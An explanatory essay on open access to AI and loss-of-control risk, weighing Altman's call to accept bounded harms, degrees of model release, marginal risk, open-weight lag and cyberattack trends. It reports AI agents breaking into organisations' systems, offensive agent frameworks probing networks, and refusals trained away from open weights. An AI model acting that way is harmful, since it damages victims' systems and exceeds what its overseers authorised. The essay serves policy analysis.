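# Open access to AI and the risk of losing control of it: which harms should society accept?

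## The proposal to accept some harms and refuse others

Open access to artificial intelligence (AI) means that the public can use capable AI systems, either over the internet or by downloading them. People use these systems to write software, study and run businesses, but some use them to commit fraud or break into computers. Many researchers and some heads of AI companies also warn of loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and regaining it is very difficult or impossible. Governments therefore have to decide how much fraud and hacking society should accept for the sake of wide access, and whether it can accept those harms without also risking a loss of control from which it could not recover.

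Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, said the world should accept harms that are limited and that people understand, but refuse catastrophic ones. He said this in an interview that the news organisation Politico published on 4 October 2026. This view, the bounded-risk position, had been taking shape in his public statements for at least twenty months.

### What Altman would accept and what he would refuse

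The interview launched Decoded, Politico's technology newsletter and podcast. Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon asked Altman how his outlook differed from that of Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic and has pressed for stricter regulation. Altman saw "a lot of daylight" between them (Sunil, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*). His main point was that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and for "people having the agency" (quoted from the podcast in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). Agency in this debate means people's ability to choose and pursue their own goals, and to share in deciding how AI changes their lives.

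The bad things Altman listed were major hacks, scams and other misuse. He said he would turn down a bargain that guaranteed none of them, because people will do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* (Forster, 2026) reports that he favours a "lighter-touch" approach to regulation and expects bad things to happen under it "as society figures out the resilience". On this account, society would accept some harm while its defences catch up. Banks, for example, would learn to spot new kinds of fraud, and software makers would fix security flaws that AI has made easier to find.

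Altman refuses to accept "the really catastrophic risk", and gave "a serious loss of control to AI" as an example. Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Shortly before making that remark, Altman told *Fortune*, in an interview Sunil also describes, that he would not accept even a one-in-ten chance that AI kills people before the end of the decade. He insisted that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not. He has also said that no laboratory has solved alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose aims match human values.

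Altman also refused to accept leaving AI in the hands of one lab, and much of his argument depends on this. *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the passage at length. Some people, he said, think AI is so dangerous that "a single lab in San Francisco should have it", keep anything bad from happening and hand out the benefits. He said he understood this view but disagreed, and called the arrangement "a completely unacceptable trade-off". In his view, things could "go horribly wrong" through too much restriction as well as too little, because people would be shut out of the power and benefits of AI and out of control over their future.

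Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports that an Anthropic spokesperson immediately told Politico that the company's proposed rules apply only to frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. In the published extracts, Altman ascribes the single-laboratory view to "people" without naming Anthropic, but he had been asked about Anthropic, and the spokesperson's reply reads as a denial that the company holds that view. The reply also narrows the dispute. Wheatley notes that Altman supports tough regulation in some areas of AI and had agreed with Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow the development of frontier models. Both companies therefore say that frontier models should face strict rules, but they disagree about how heavy those rules should be and how much public access would remain.

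The first hostile reactions raised questions of consent and of who profits, and had little to do with where Altman drew his line. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, objected that "a handful of tech oligarchs" should not make such a decision for everyone else. The week before, his state had asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails approved by a third party. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and long-standing AI sceptic, took Altman to be telling the public to put up with harm so that AI companies could become rich and powerful. Sunil reports both remarks. The questions they raise would remain even if Altman had put the line in exactly the right place.

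### Earlier and more cautious versions

In his February 2025 blog essay *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that society would have to accept trade-offs between safety and individual empowerment. He expected that OpenAI would need to give people more control over the technology than it had in the past, including by publishing more of it openly. He also expected some safety limits to be unpopular. These views resemble the later argument in outline, but the essay does not sort harms into those to accept and those to refuse.

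Altman did some of that sorting in September 2025, when he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that it was not in society's interest for ChatGPT to help people build biological weapons. He said the harder cases lay in the grey areas between curiosity and danger. Fortune (2025) also reports that Altman had once worried that AI would concentrate influence in a few corporations, but that the spread of the technology had made him more hopeful. The biological weapons example helps to interpret the October interview. A person who uses a chatbot to make a pathogen is misusing it, and no AI system has escaped anyone's control, yet Altman puts the case firmly among the harms to refuse. He is therefore separating smaller harms from larger ones, rather than harms that people do with AI from harms that AI systems do on their own.

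OpenAI's fullest statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), came on 26 April 2026. It lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The fear of concentrated power in the interview also appears here. Altman wrote that either a few companies will use and control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and he thought the second much better. He also wrote that users should have as much autonomy as the company can reasonably allow.

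The April text is much more careful about harm than the published extracts from the October interview, which on their own could suggest that small harms should simply be accepted. It gives OpenAI a duty to prevent catastrophic harm, minimise "local harms" and avoid "potential corrosive societal effects". When the company is unsure, it is to err on the side of caution and relax its constraints only as evidence comes in. Altman also allowed that OpenAI might at times have to trade some empowerment for more resilience, and at other times have to work with governments and competitors to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

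The two statements are compatible, because a company can reduce scams as much as possible and still refuse to eliminate them by denying the public access to AI. But the April text commits OpenAI to more than the October formula does, and on one point it supports the governor of Florida. Altman wrote that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not be "just made by AI labs". Seven months earlier, he had told Carlson that he and OpenAI's board had the final say over ChatGPT's code of behaviour.

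Altman worries that people might come to rely on AI without noticing, a harm that doesn't fit neatly into either half of the formula because it is not a scam, a hack or a takeover by machines. News From The States, a US news outlet, reports that this concerned him more than loss of control, which he called very unlikely but possible. He said society could "veer in a sort of strange direction" with no malice on anyone's part, and he already saw mild cases in young people who let ChatGPT make life-altering decisions for them.

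### Models, weights, agents and the frontier

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training and only slightly from rules that a programmer wrote. To train a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, the developer has the program predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to improve the next predictions. Further training turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests.

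The model's internal numbers are called parameters, or weights. A large model has many billions of them, and they hold nearly everything that training has produced. They are stored as a file, which takes a data centre and a great deal of money to produce but can be copied onto a storage drive. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

An AI agent is a model with tools and a task. Software passes the model's output to a tool, such as a web browser or command line, then returns the result to the model and repeats this until the task is done or someone stops it. Much of the current worry about loss of control concerns agents because they take the steps themselves, whereas a chatbot's bad advice takes effect only if a person acts on it.

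A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, so a rule that covers only frontier models will cover different models every year. OpenAI considered GPT-2, a language model it built in 2019, advanced enough that it at first held back the full weights for fear of misuse. Altman now calls that worry misplaced. He also credits the episode with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successively stronger systems so that society can adjust to each before the next arrives.

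### Two meanings of open access

People who argue about "open" AI often mean different things by it. With hosted access, such as ChatGPT, the model stays on its provider's computers and people use it over the internet. The provider can monitor use, refuse requests, change the model or close an account. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot see what people do with them or take them back, and a user with some skill can train away the model's built-in refusals. Many writers call such models "open-source", although developers often publish the weights without the data or the code that produced them.

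An argument for offering access to a hosted model does not automatically justify releasing its weights, or vice versa. If a hosted model turns out to be unexpectedly good at fraud, its provider can tighten the safeguards the same day, but it cannot do this for weights that people have already downloaded. The benefits also differ. Unlike a hosted service, downloaded weights let a hospital keep patient records on its own machines and let a researcher study the model's internals, though most people who want help with a letter will never notice the difference.

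Altman's statements cover both kinds. In his 2025 essay, he looked forward to more open publication. *Our principles* speaks of putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", a goal that hosted products would meet. Sunil reports that, around the time of the Decoded interview, Altman warned in *Vanity Fair* of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from rivals' open-source models and suggested that OpenAI could help its customers defend themselves. One can consistently believe that everyone should have AI and that some ways of supplying it are more dangerous than others. But someone who hears only that AI should "stay open to the public" cannot tell which kind of supply the speaker is defending.

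### The argument in five premises

Altman was answering a reporter's questions and did not number his reasons. Set out in order, and in terms general enough that people who have no interest in OpenAI could hold them, they come to this:

- Premise 1: Most harms from widely available AI are bounded and understood.
- Premise 2: The benefits and human agency that wide access brings outweigh those harms.
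- Premise 3: Preventing nearly all those harms would require concentrating control over AI, which would cost more than it saves.
- Premise 4: Catastrophic risks, above all loss of control, should be refused whatever the benefits.
- Premise 5: Rules can separate the two kinds of risk by restricting only frontier models.
- Conclusion: Society should keep AI widely available and accept the bounded, understood harms that follow, while restricting frontier models as far as refusing catastrophic risk requires.

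Altman named two separate conditions, "bounded" and "understood." A harm is bounded if society could survive and recover from its worst plausible case. It is understood if people know its causes and frequency well enough to estimate and manage it. Payment-card fraud meets both conditions, because banks count it, price it into their fees and refund most victims, and no plausible amount of it would destroy a country. A catastrophic risk is a chance of very large harm that may be irreversible, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of people's power over their own future.

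The first three premises support accepting some harms. Premise 2 weighs the goods against the harms, and Premise 3 adds that the alternative has drawbacks of its own, which is the point of Altman's remark about the single laboratory. Premise 3 applies only to preventing *nearly all* the harms, so someone can agree with it and still want stronger measures against scams than OpenAI would like, provided those measures stop well short of denying the public access.

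Premise 4 excludes one class of risk from the weighing. No amount of cured diseases or cheap legal advice is supposed to justify a serious chance of losing control. The argument therefore needs a way to separate the risks that can be weighed against benefits from those that can't. Premise 5 supplies one in practice by restricting only the few most capable models. Anthropic's reply to Altman relies on much the same assumption. If Premise 5 fails, a society could still believe the other four premises, but it would have no way to act on all of them at once.

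Accelerationists, who hold that faster and less restricted AI development is better for humanity, reject Premise 4 and doubt that the rules in Premise 5 would stay limited to the frontier. Precautionary critics, who would restrict or halt AI until its gravest risks are shown to be low, reject Premise 1. They also dispute Premise 5, denying that the harms to accept can be separated so cleanly from the harms to refuse.

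## Degrees of access and the risk that each release adds

The developer of a new AI model can keep it for its own staff, share it with chosen partners, sell the public access to it as an online service, or publish the weights for anyone to copy. This choice determines who can use the model and what the developer can still do when someone uses it to empty bank accounts or shut down a hospital's computers. Accepting the harms of "open access" may therefore mean accepting a little harm or a great deal, depending on the form of access.

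### From internal use to full release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for governments with guidance from more than 100 experts, ranks ways of sharing a model from fully closed to fully open. The table here follows that ranking, except that it groups all hosted services together and adds a row for selected partners.

| Degree of access | What users can do | Powers the developer keeps |
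|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Only the developer's staff can run the model | Monitoring, refusing, updating and revoking |
| Selected partners | Chosen companies, auditors or government testers can use or examine it | The same four, if the model stays on the developer's machines |
| Public hosted service | Anyone with an account can send requests, through an app or through their own software | The same four, over a far larger number of strangers |
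| Open weights | Anyone can download, run, modify and share the model | None over copies already made, apart from the terms of a licence |
| Weights, data and code | Anyone can also study how the developer trained the model, and train a new one the same way | None over copies already made, apart from any licence |

Developers have the most control over models they use only internally, as long as nobody steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief would have the same access that an open release gives the public, but to the most capable models, which their developers may never have meant to publish.

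Partner access lets a developer look for problems while it can still identify every user. Bengio and colleagues describe "staged" release, in which a developer gives a model to progressively larger groups and fixes what each group finds. The US government is now one such partner. Under a voluntary framework, companies can submit closed models for official review on agreed security terms, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But if a company stops at this stage, Altman's complaint about the single laboratory applies, because the company decides who gets the benefits.

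A hosted service can reach hundreds of millions of people while the provider keeps all four powers. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes), but the altered copy stays on the provider's computers.

These powers work only against users the provider detects. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. As Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), officials distinguished ordinary distillation from covert copying on an industrial scale, which can involve fraudulent accounts. If they are right about Moonshot, Anthropic's control over its service did not stop a competitor from using that service to build an open-weight model.

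Open weights give users benefits that no hosted service can. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists several in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Users can keep their data to themselves, adapt the model to a particular task, and pay only for computing power. They can also build on the model knowing that no provider can alter or retire it. Bengio and colleagues add that groups without the money to train a large model can fine-tune a published one for a minority language or for medical note-taking.

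Very few developers publish the data and code along with the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the recipe for its training data. A Swiss public consortium did publish all three for a national model it trained on public supercomputers. A full release helps outsiders find out why a model behaves as it does, but it also reveals the developer's trade secrets. The developer loses hardly any further control, because it gave that up when it published the weights.

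### Why a release cannot be undone

A copy of a published model runs without any connection to the company that made it, so the company cannot switch it off or count the other copies. Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can remove a model, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers. Removal does little to stop determined ones, who can use a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

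The developer of an open-weight model also can't reliably correct a flaw after release. The developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch to it, and anyone who finds the flaw useful has no reason to. Businesses that have built the old version into their products keep its weaknesses too.

The safeguards that come with a downloaded model, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, offer limited protection because anyone who has the weights can change them. AISI reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models.

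Developers can reduce the risk further before release. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful knowledge from the model. OpenAI used some of the newer techniques on the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and reported that even versions retrained for harm stayed below its thresholds for high capability. Researchers still find it hard to measure how well such defences would work against real attackers.

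Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but it may still be safe if the model could do little damage with its safeguards removed. A developer that wrongly withholds the weights can publish them a month later, with only that month's benefits lost, but it cannot take back weights it has published by mistake. This is a reason to want stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before offering the same model as a hosted service.

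### Marginal risk and how it adds up

Any new model arrives in a world that already has search engines, textbooks and many earlier models. It would be unfair to blame the new one for a fraud that the old ones would have made just as easy. Researchers therefore often assess a release by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to what is already there:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without the release

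If scammers can already choose among several models that write convincing emails, releasing one more adds almost nothing to the risk of fraud. Judging each release by the risk it adds lets a university publish a modest model without being held responsible for everything people do with AI. It also directs attention to releases that give attackers something new.

Bengio and colleagues raise two difficulties with judging each release by the risk it adds. First, the effect of a release is hard to estimate because it depends on who uses the release and for what. Second, even with perfect estimates, risks that seem acceptable one at a time can compound into a large total.

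Suppose that twenty developers each release a model, and that each release raises the yearly chance of some large disaster by 0.1 percentage points. A regulator who judges each release separately would consider its risk negligible and allow all twenty. Together, they raise the yearly chance by two percentage points. Over ten years, the chance that these releases lead to at least one such disaster is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, compared with about 1% for a single release.

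The regulator's arithmetic in this example is correct, but the baseline changes with each release. When the twentieth model comes up for review, "risk without the release" already includes the risk added by the previous nineteen, so the regulator considers only what the twentieth adds and never has to approve the two points as a whole.

Marginal risk can even be zero when the total danger has grown. Suppose two companies are about to publish models with the same dangerous skill, and either model alone would raise the yearly risk by one point. Each company can truthfully say that its own release will make no difference because the other's model is coming out anyway. Each release then has a marginal risk of zero, although together they raise the yearly risk by one point.

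If anyone could estimate the total risk from all releases, a regulator could avoid both problems by setting a limit on that total and assessing how much of it each release would use up. Until then, marginal risk is useful for comparing releases, but it is a poor basis for Premise 1, the claim that most harms from widely available AI are bounded and understood. That premise concerns the combined effect of all releases, so showing that each one adds little risk does not establish it.

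### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The risk that an open-weight model adds depends heavily on what closed models can already do. If it trails them by years, defenders will have had that time to get used to its abilities. But if it trails by only weeks, anyone can soon run a model on their own computer with abilities that providers were recently restricting, and without those safeguards.

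The newest measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones dates from 3 December 2026. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model matched its score and the day its weights could be downloaded. The scores come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose Progress Index puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the passage of time alone had widened the gap to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were roughly two to six months behind at release.

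The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, compared with its October 2025 estimate of about three months. The gap in general ability has therefore stayed at a few months for some time, and these figures show no clear sign that it is about to close.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It gave the models 70 short tasks, in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking codes, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier.

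AISI also tested whether models could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on a smaller set of tests. The simulations also lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

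Other testers broadly agree. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American evaluation but remained well below the frontier, according to Aspen Digital. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in hacking, with GLM-5.3 in the lead among them. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the difference between their figures doesn't show that the gap widened over the summer.

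All these estimates could be too high or too low. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests may overstate the open models' abilities. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would also make the true gap longer. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best results from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

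A model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Price also affects the risk. AISI estimated that a long attack simulation cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with similar closed models.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before everyone else has similar tools. Premise 5, which would restrict only frontier models, depends on defenders having enough time to do this. If the rule stopped applying to a given level of ability once better models existed, models it restricted this month could be free to download about half a year later.

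### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 made this a political fight. It performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the price, and US companies were already turning to Chinese open-weight models to save money. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the US government might ban the most advanced of these models. Officials had considered several ways to do this the year before, including putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access without a licence. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked those plans, but some of these colleagues had since left and the idea was gaining support again.

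Four days later a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging the US government not to restrict open models. Axios attributes it to Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising it. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Altman's company, OpenAI, was a late signatory, joining about two months before he warned of the cyberattacks that rivals' open models would bring.

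The signatories' case for open weights is about power as much as price. They write that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without depending on one supplier, and that the competition spreads the gains more widely. They also argue that a few closed models would be single points of failure, whereas many people can inspect an open model and repair its flaws. Much of this supports Premise 3, the claim that preventing nearly all harm would concentrate control over AI to an unacceptable degree.

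Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July, in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not reach the people likely to launch a cyberattack or a biological attack, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

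Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government could build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. That danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and a model trained in secret for an army might be the worst case. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop industrial-scale distillation. His third proposal, which directly concerns access, would require all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release.

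The two sides agree on more than their quarrel suggested. Both oppose a ban, accept that open weights widen access, encourage competition and give customers more control, and favor targeted measures against unlawful copying. The signatories also concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", which is what troubles Amodei.

They disagree about what follows from it. The signatories believe that openness may be one of the most important routes to safety, partly because defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that attackers will gain more, above all in biology, and he wants each model tested to settle the question. The signatories prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That would be a sensible standard for a hosted service, whose provider can respond soon after something goes wrong. But once published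 weights have caused demonstrated harm, the last chance to act has passed. Amodei has the better argument on this point, and the signatories accept the premise it rests on.

Amodei says that testing would work only if it were global and the Chinese government took part. He thinks China might agree, out of self-interest, to limited cooperation against biological weapons. If it refused, American tests would hold back American models while Chinese laboratories kept publishing theirs. Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia and Dell, which signed the letter, sell the hardware needed to run open ones.

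Washington did not impose the ban. The voluntary framework that followed in August explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. In November officials were considering the milder step of requiring US companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). A ban would in any case have come too late for the models that prompted it. Just Security noted in August that nobody can recall weights like those of Kimi K3 once people have them on their own machines.

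## What makes a harm bounded and understood

Nobody can take back a published model, so a society that plans to accept the harms of open access has to judge them before it has seen them all. Premise 1 is the judgement that most harms from widely available AI are *bounded* and *understood*. These two words cover four properties, and a harm can have some without the others.

- Limited size: society could survive the worst plausible case.
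- Known frequency: people have counted enough cases to estimate how many the next year will bring.
- Reversibility: someone can restore what the victim lost, or pay for it.
- Independence: one case doesn't set off others, and the cases don't share a single cause.

Losses from stolen card numbers are well counted, mostly independent of one another, too small to threaten a country's survival, and reversible. Road deaths share the first three properties, but nobody can reverse them. A bank run starts with a few customers withdrawing their savings, but the withdrawals aren't independent, because each one gives the next customer a reason to hurry.

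Independence is the easiest of the four to overlook, because neither "bounded" nor "understood" obviously includes it. It matters because small harms can be unbounded in total if they happen together. Police and insurers can handle ten thousand computer break-ins spread over a year, but the same number on one morning, through one flaw in a program that every bank uses, might stop a country's payments.

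Whether a harm can be reversed depends on how far it has progressed. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) divide this progression into use, initial harm and impact. In their example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails, uses the emails to steal files from an arms manufacturer, and sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon. Society can make it harder to target the emails, train staff to spot them, or plant false documents among the real ones. The manufacturer can change its passwords after the break-in, but nobody can get the design back once the foreign state has it.

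### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, though people usually use one word for both. Under risk, people do not know the outcome but do know the odds, either because they can calculate them, as with dice, or because they have long records of similar cases, as with house fires. Under uncertainty, they have no sound basis for the odds because the case is too unlike earlier ones. One of Knight's examples of risk was the bursting of champagne bottles. A producer loses a nearly constant share of bottles every year, so the loss becomes an ordinary cost of the business.

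People can also put a number on an uncertain event. Most specialists will give one if asked for the chance that someone will use AI to start a pandemic, but their answers may differ by a factor of a hundred, and there is no record of past cases to check them against. A society that accepts such an uncertainty is relying on somebody's guess, whereas with a risk in Knight's sense it would know roughly how much harm to expect.

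### Two harms with the same average cost

Suppose a small country produces $5 billion a year and AI has brought it two new harms. Scammers succeed 10,000 times a year and take $1,000 each time. There is also a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that costs $10 billion.

Scams: 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million a year

Disaster: 1/1,000 × $10 billion = $10 million a year on average

If the scams are independent, their number will rarely stray more than a couple of hundred from 10,000, so the country loses between $9.8 million and $10.2 million in almost every year. It can budget for that, and even three times as many scams would cost it less than 1% of its income. The disaster costs nothing in 999 years out of 1,000, and in the remaining one it costs everything the country produces in two years. Only the scams are bounded. (The United States could survive the loss of $10 billion, so whether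 a harm is bounded depends partly on who bears it.)

This country has ten million scams for each disaster, so nearly all of its harmful events are bounded. But disasters account for half the expected loss. Premise 1 is about "most harms", so it can be true by number while leaving out much of the damage.

Several years without a disaster wouldn't help much in estimating the risk. If the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the country has a 99% chance of getting through a decade without one. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, it still has a 90% chance of doing so. Ten calm years therefore hardly distinguish an expected yearly loss of $10 million from one of $100 million. To rule out a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the country would need about 3,000 years without a disaster, and the odds would have to stay the same throughout. With AI, the odds change whenever someone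 releases a better model.

### Heavy tails

Real harms come in many sizes. For some kinds, the largest cases are so rare that most records miss them, yet so large that they make up most of the total. Statisticians call the distribution of such losses heavy-tailed. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a loss X exceeds some amount x is

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α, for x ≥ m

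Here m is the smallest possible loss, and the exponent α sets how quickly large losses become rare. When α is 2, losses above ten times a given size are a hundred times rarer; when α is 1, they are only ten times rarer. The average loss is

mean = αm / (α − 1) if α > 1, and infinite if α ≤ 1

With an exponent of 1 and a smallest loss of $1,000, losses between $1,000 and $10,000 add about $2,300 to the average. Losses between $10,000 and $100,000 are ten times rarer but ten times larger, so they add another $2,300, as does every tenfold band after that. Because there is no largest band, the average is infinite. With an exponent below 1, each band adds more than the one before.

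There is a limit to how much the world can lose. This makes the average loss finite, but the average then depends mostly on where the limit is. With an exponent of one half and again a smallest loss of $1,000, half of all losses are below $4,000. The average is about $1 million if no loss can exceed $1 billion, and about $32 million if losses can reach $1 trillion. In the trillion-dollar case, an insurer with 100 claims has about a 90% chance of never having seen a loss above $1 billion, and will probably greatly underestimate the average. Recording more claims won't fix this soon, because the insurer needs to know how bad the worst case could be.

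Researchers disagree about how heavy-tailed the harm from computer crime is. Maillart and Sornette, in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010), estimated a tail exponent of about 0.7 for the number of people whose personal records a data breach exposes, which is too low for the distribution to have a finite mean. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, in *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), fitted breach sizes with a log-normal distribution, which is also very uneven but has a finite mean. The evidence for a very heavy tail is clearer for epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb, in *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020), examined 72 major outbreaks since antiquity and found a tail so heavy that the number of deaths has no stable average.

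### Fraud

The verdicts below are judgements on the evidence as of early December 2026. The table separates break-ins at single organisations from attacks on software or infrastructure that many organisations share, because these two kinds of attack differ most on independence.

| Harm | Limited size | Known frequency | Reversible | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Yes | Yes, in total | Mostly | Mostly |
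| Attack on one organisation | Usually | Not at present | Mostly | Partly |
| Attack on shared software or infrastructure | Not shown | No | Partly | No |
| Biological misuse that starts an epidemic | No | No | No | No |

Fraud is the harm most like Knight's champagne bottles. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report 2024* put reported losses from all online crime, with or without AI, at $16.6 billion, which is less than a tenth of 1% of what the US economy produces in a year. Many thefts go unreported, but even losses ten times as large would not threaten the country. A single case can still be large. In early 2024, criminals faked the faces and voices of colleagues on a video call with an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong, who then paid out about $25 million, but the firm stayed in business.

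Banks can also spread the cost. Since October 2024, British rules have required them to refund up to £85,000 to most people whom criminals trick into sending a bank transfer. Refunds do not undo the distress, and some victims get nothing back, so the evidence supports calling the harm only "mostly reversible".

It is harder to know how much of this fraud involves AI. In its review of Anthropic's first year of data on misuse, the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models, and that capable criminals may choose open models to avoid being watched. In those data, the use of AI to improve phishing (deceptive emails that steal passwords or money) fell by 8.6%, which the firm takes as a sign that attackers had moved on to more serious work. But customers report thefts to their banks whichever model wrote the message, so total fraud can be counted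 without knowing AI's share, and the total is enough for deciding whether society can live with it.

Frauds are less independent of one another than they were, because a good voice-cloning tool can help every scammer at once. But each theft still has to go through a payment system, and a bank that sees a new trick can slow transfers or ask for a second check. Fraud passes all four tests as long as banks can do that.

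### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Computer attacks looked almost as manageable until recently. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026), officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still saw no such rise when it launched its annual report on 3 November. The developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in the previous month.

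Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements may be compatible, since attacks could have risen markedly and still lagged behind the fixes. But attacks had already been rising for two months by the time a company could have taken comfort from the earlier statement.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the spring daily rate, though nobody has established how many of the breaches involved AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

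Attackers mostly adapt their tools from legitimate ones. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that security testers built to let an AI agent probe a network. Attackers connect them to a cheap open-weight model, or to a closed model through an illegal reseller, so closed models are part of the problem too. The agent then quickly searches an organisation's internet-facing systems for weak points and learns from its failures. One such framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an October break-in at the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

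The NCSC's account partly supports Premise 1. None of the weaknesses were new, the attacks are easy to detect for now, and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. We therefore understand the causes of the attacks well, but not how often to expect them, because last spring's figures no longer predict this winter's.

The size of the harm is also unsettled in many cases. Faisal (2026) notes in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime, while others left the attackers with a foothold in the network for later use. Downtime ends when someone restores the system, but attackers with a foothold may never use it, or may use it a month later to reach the organisation's suppliers and customers. Nobody can say early on how much harm such an attack will cause.

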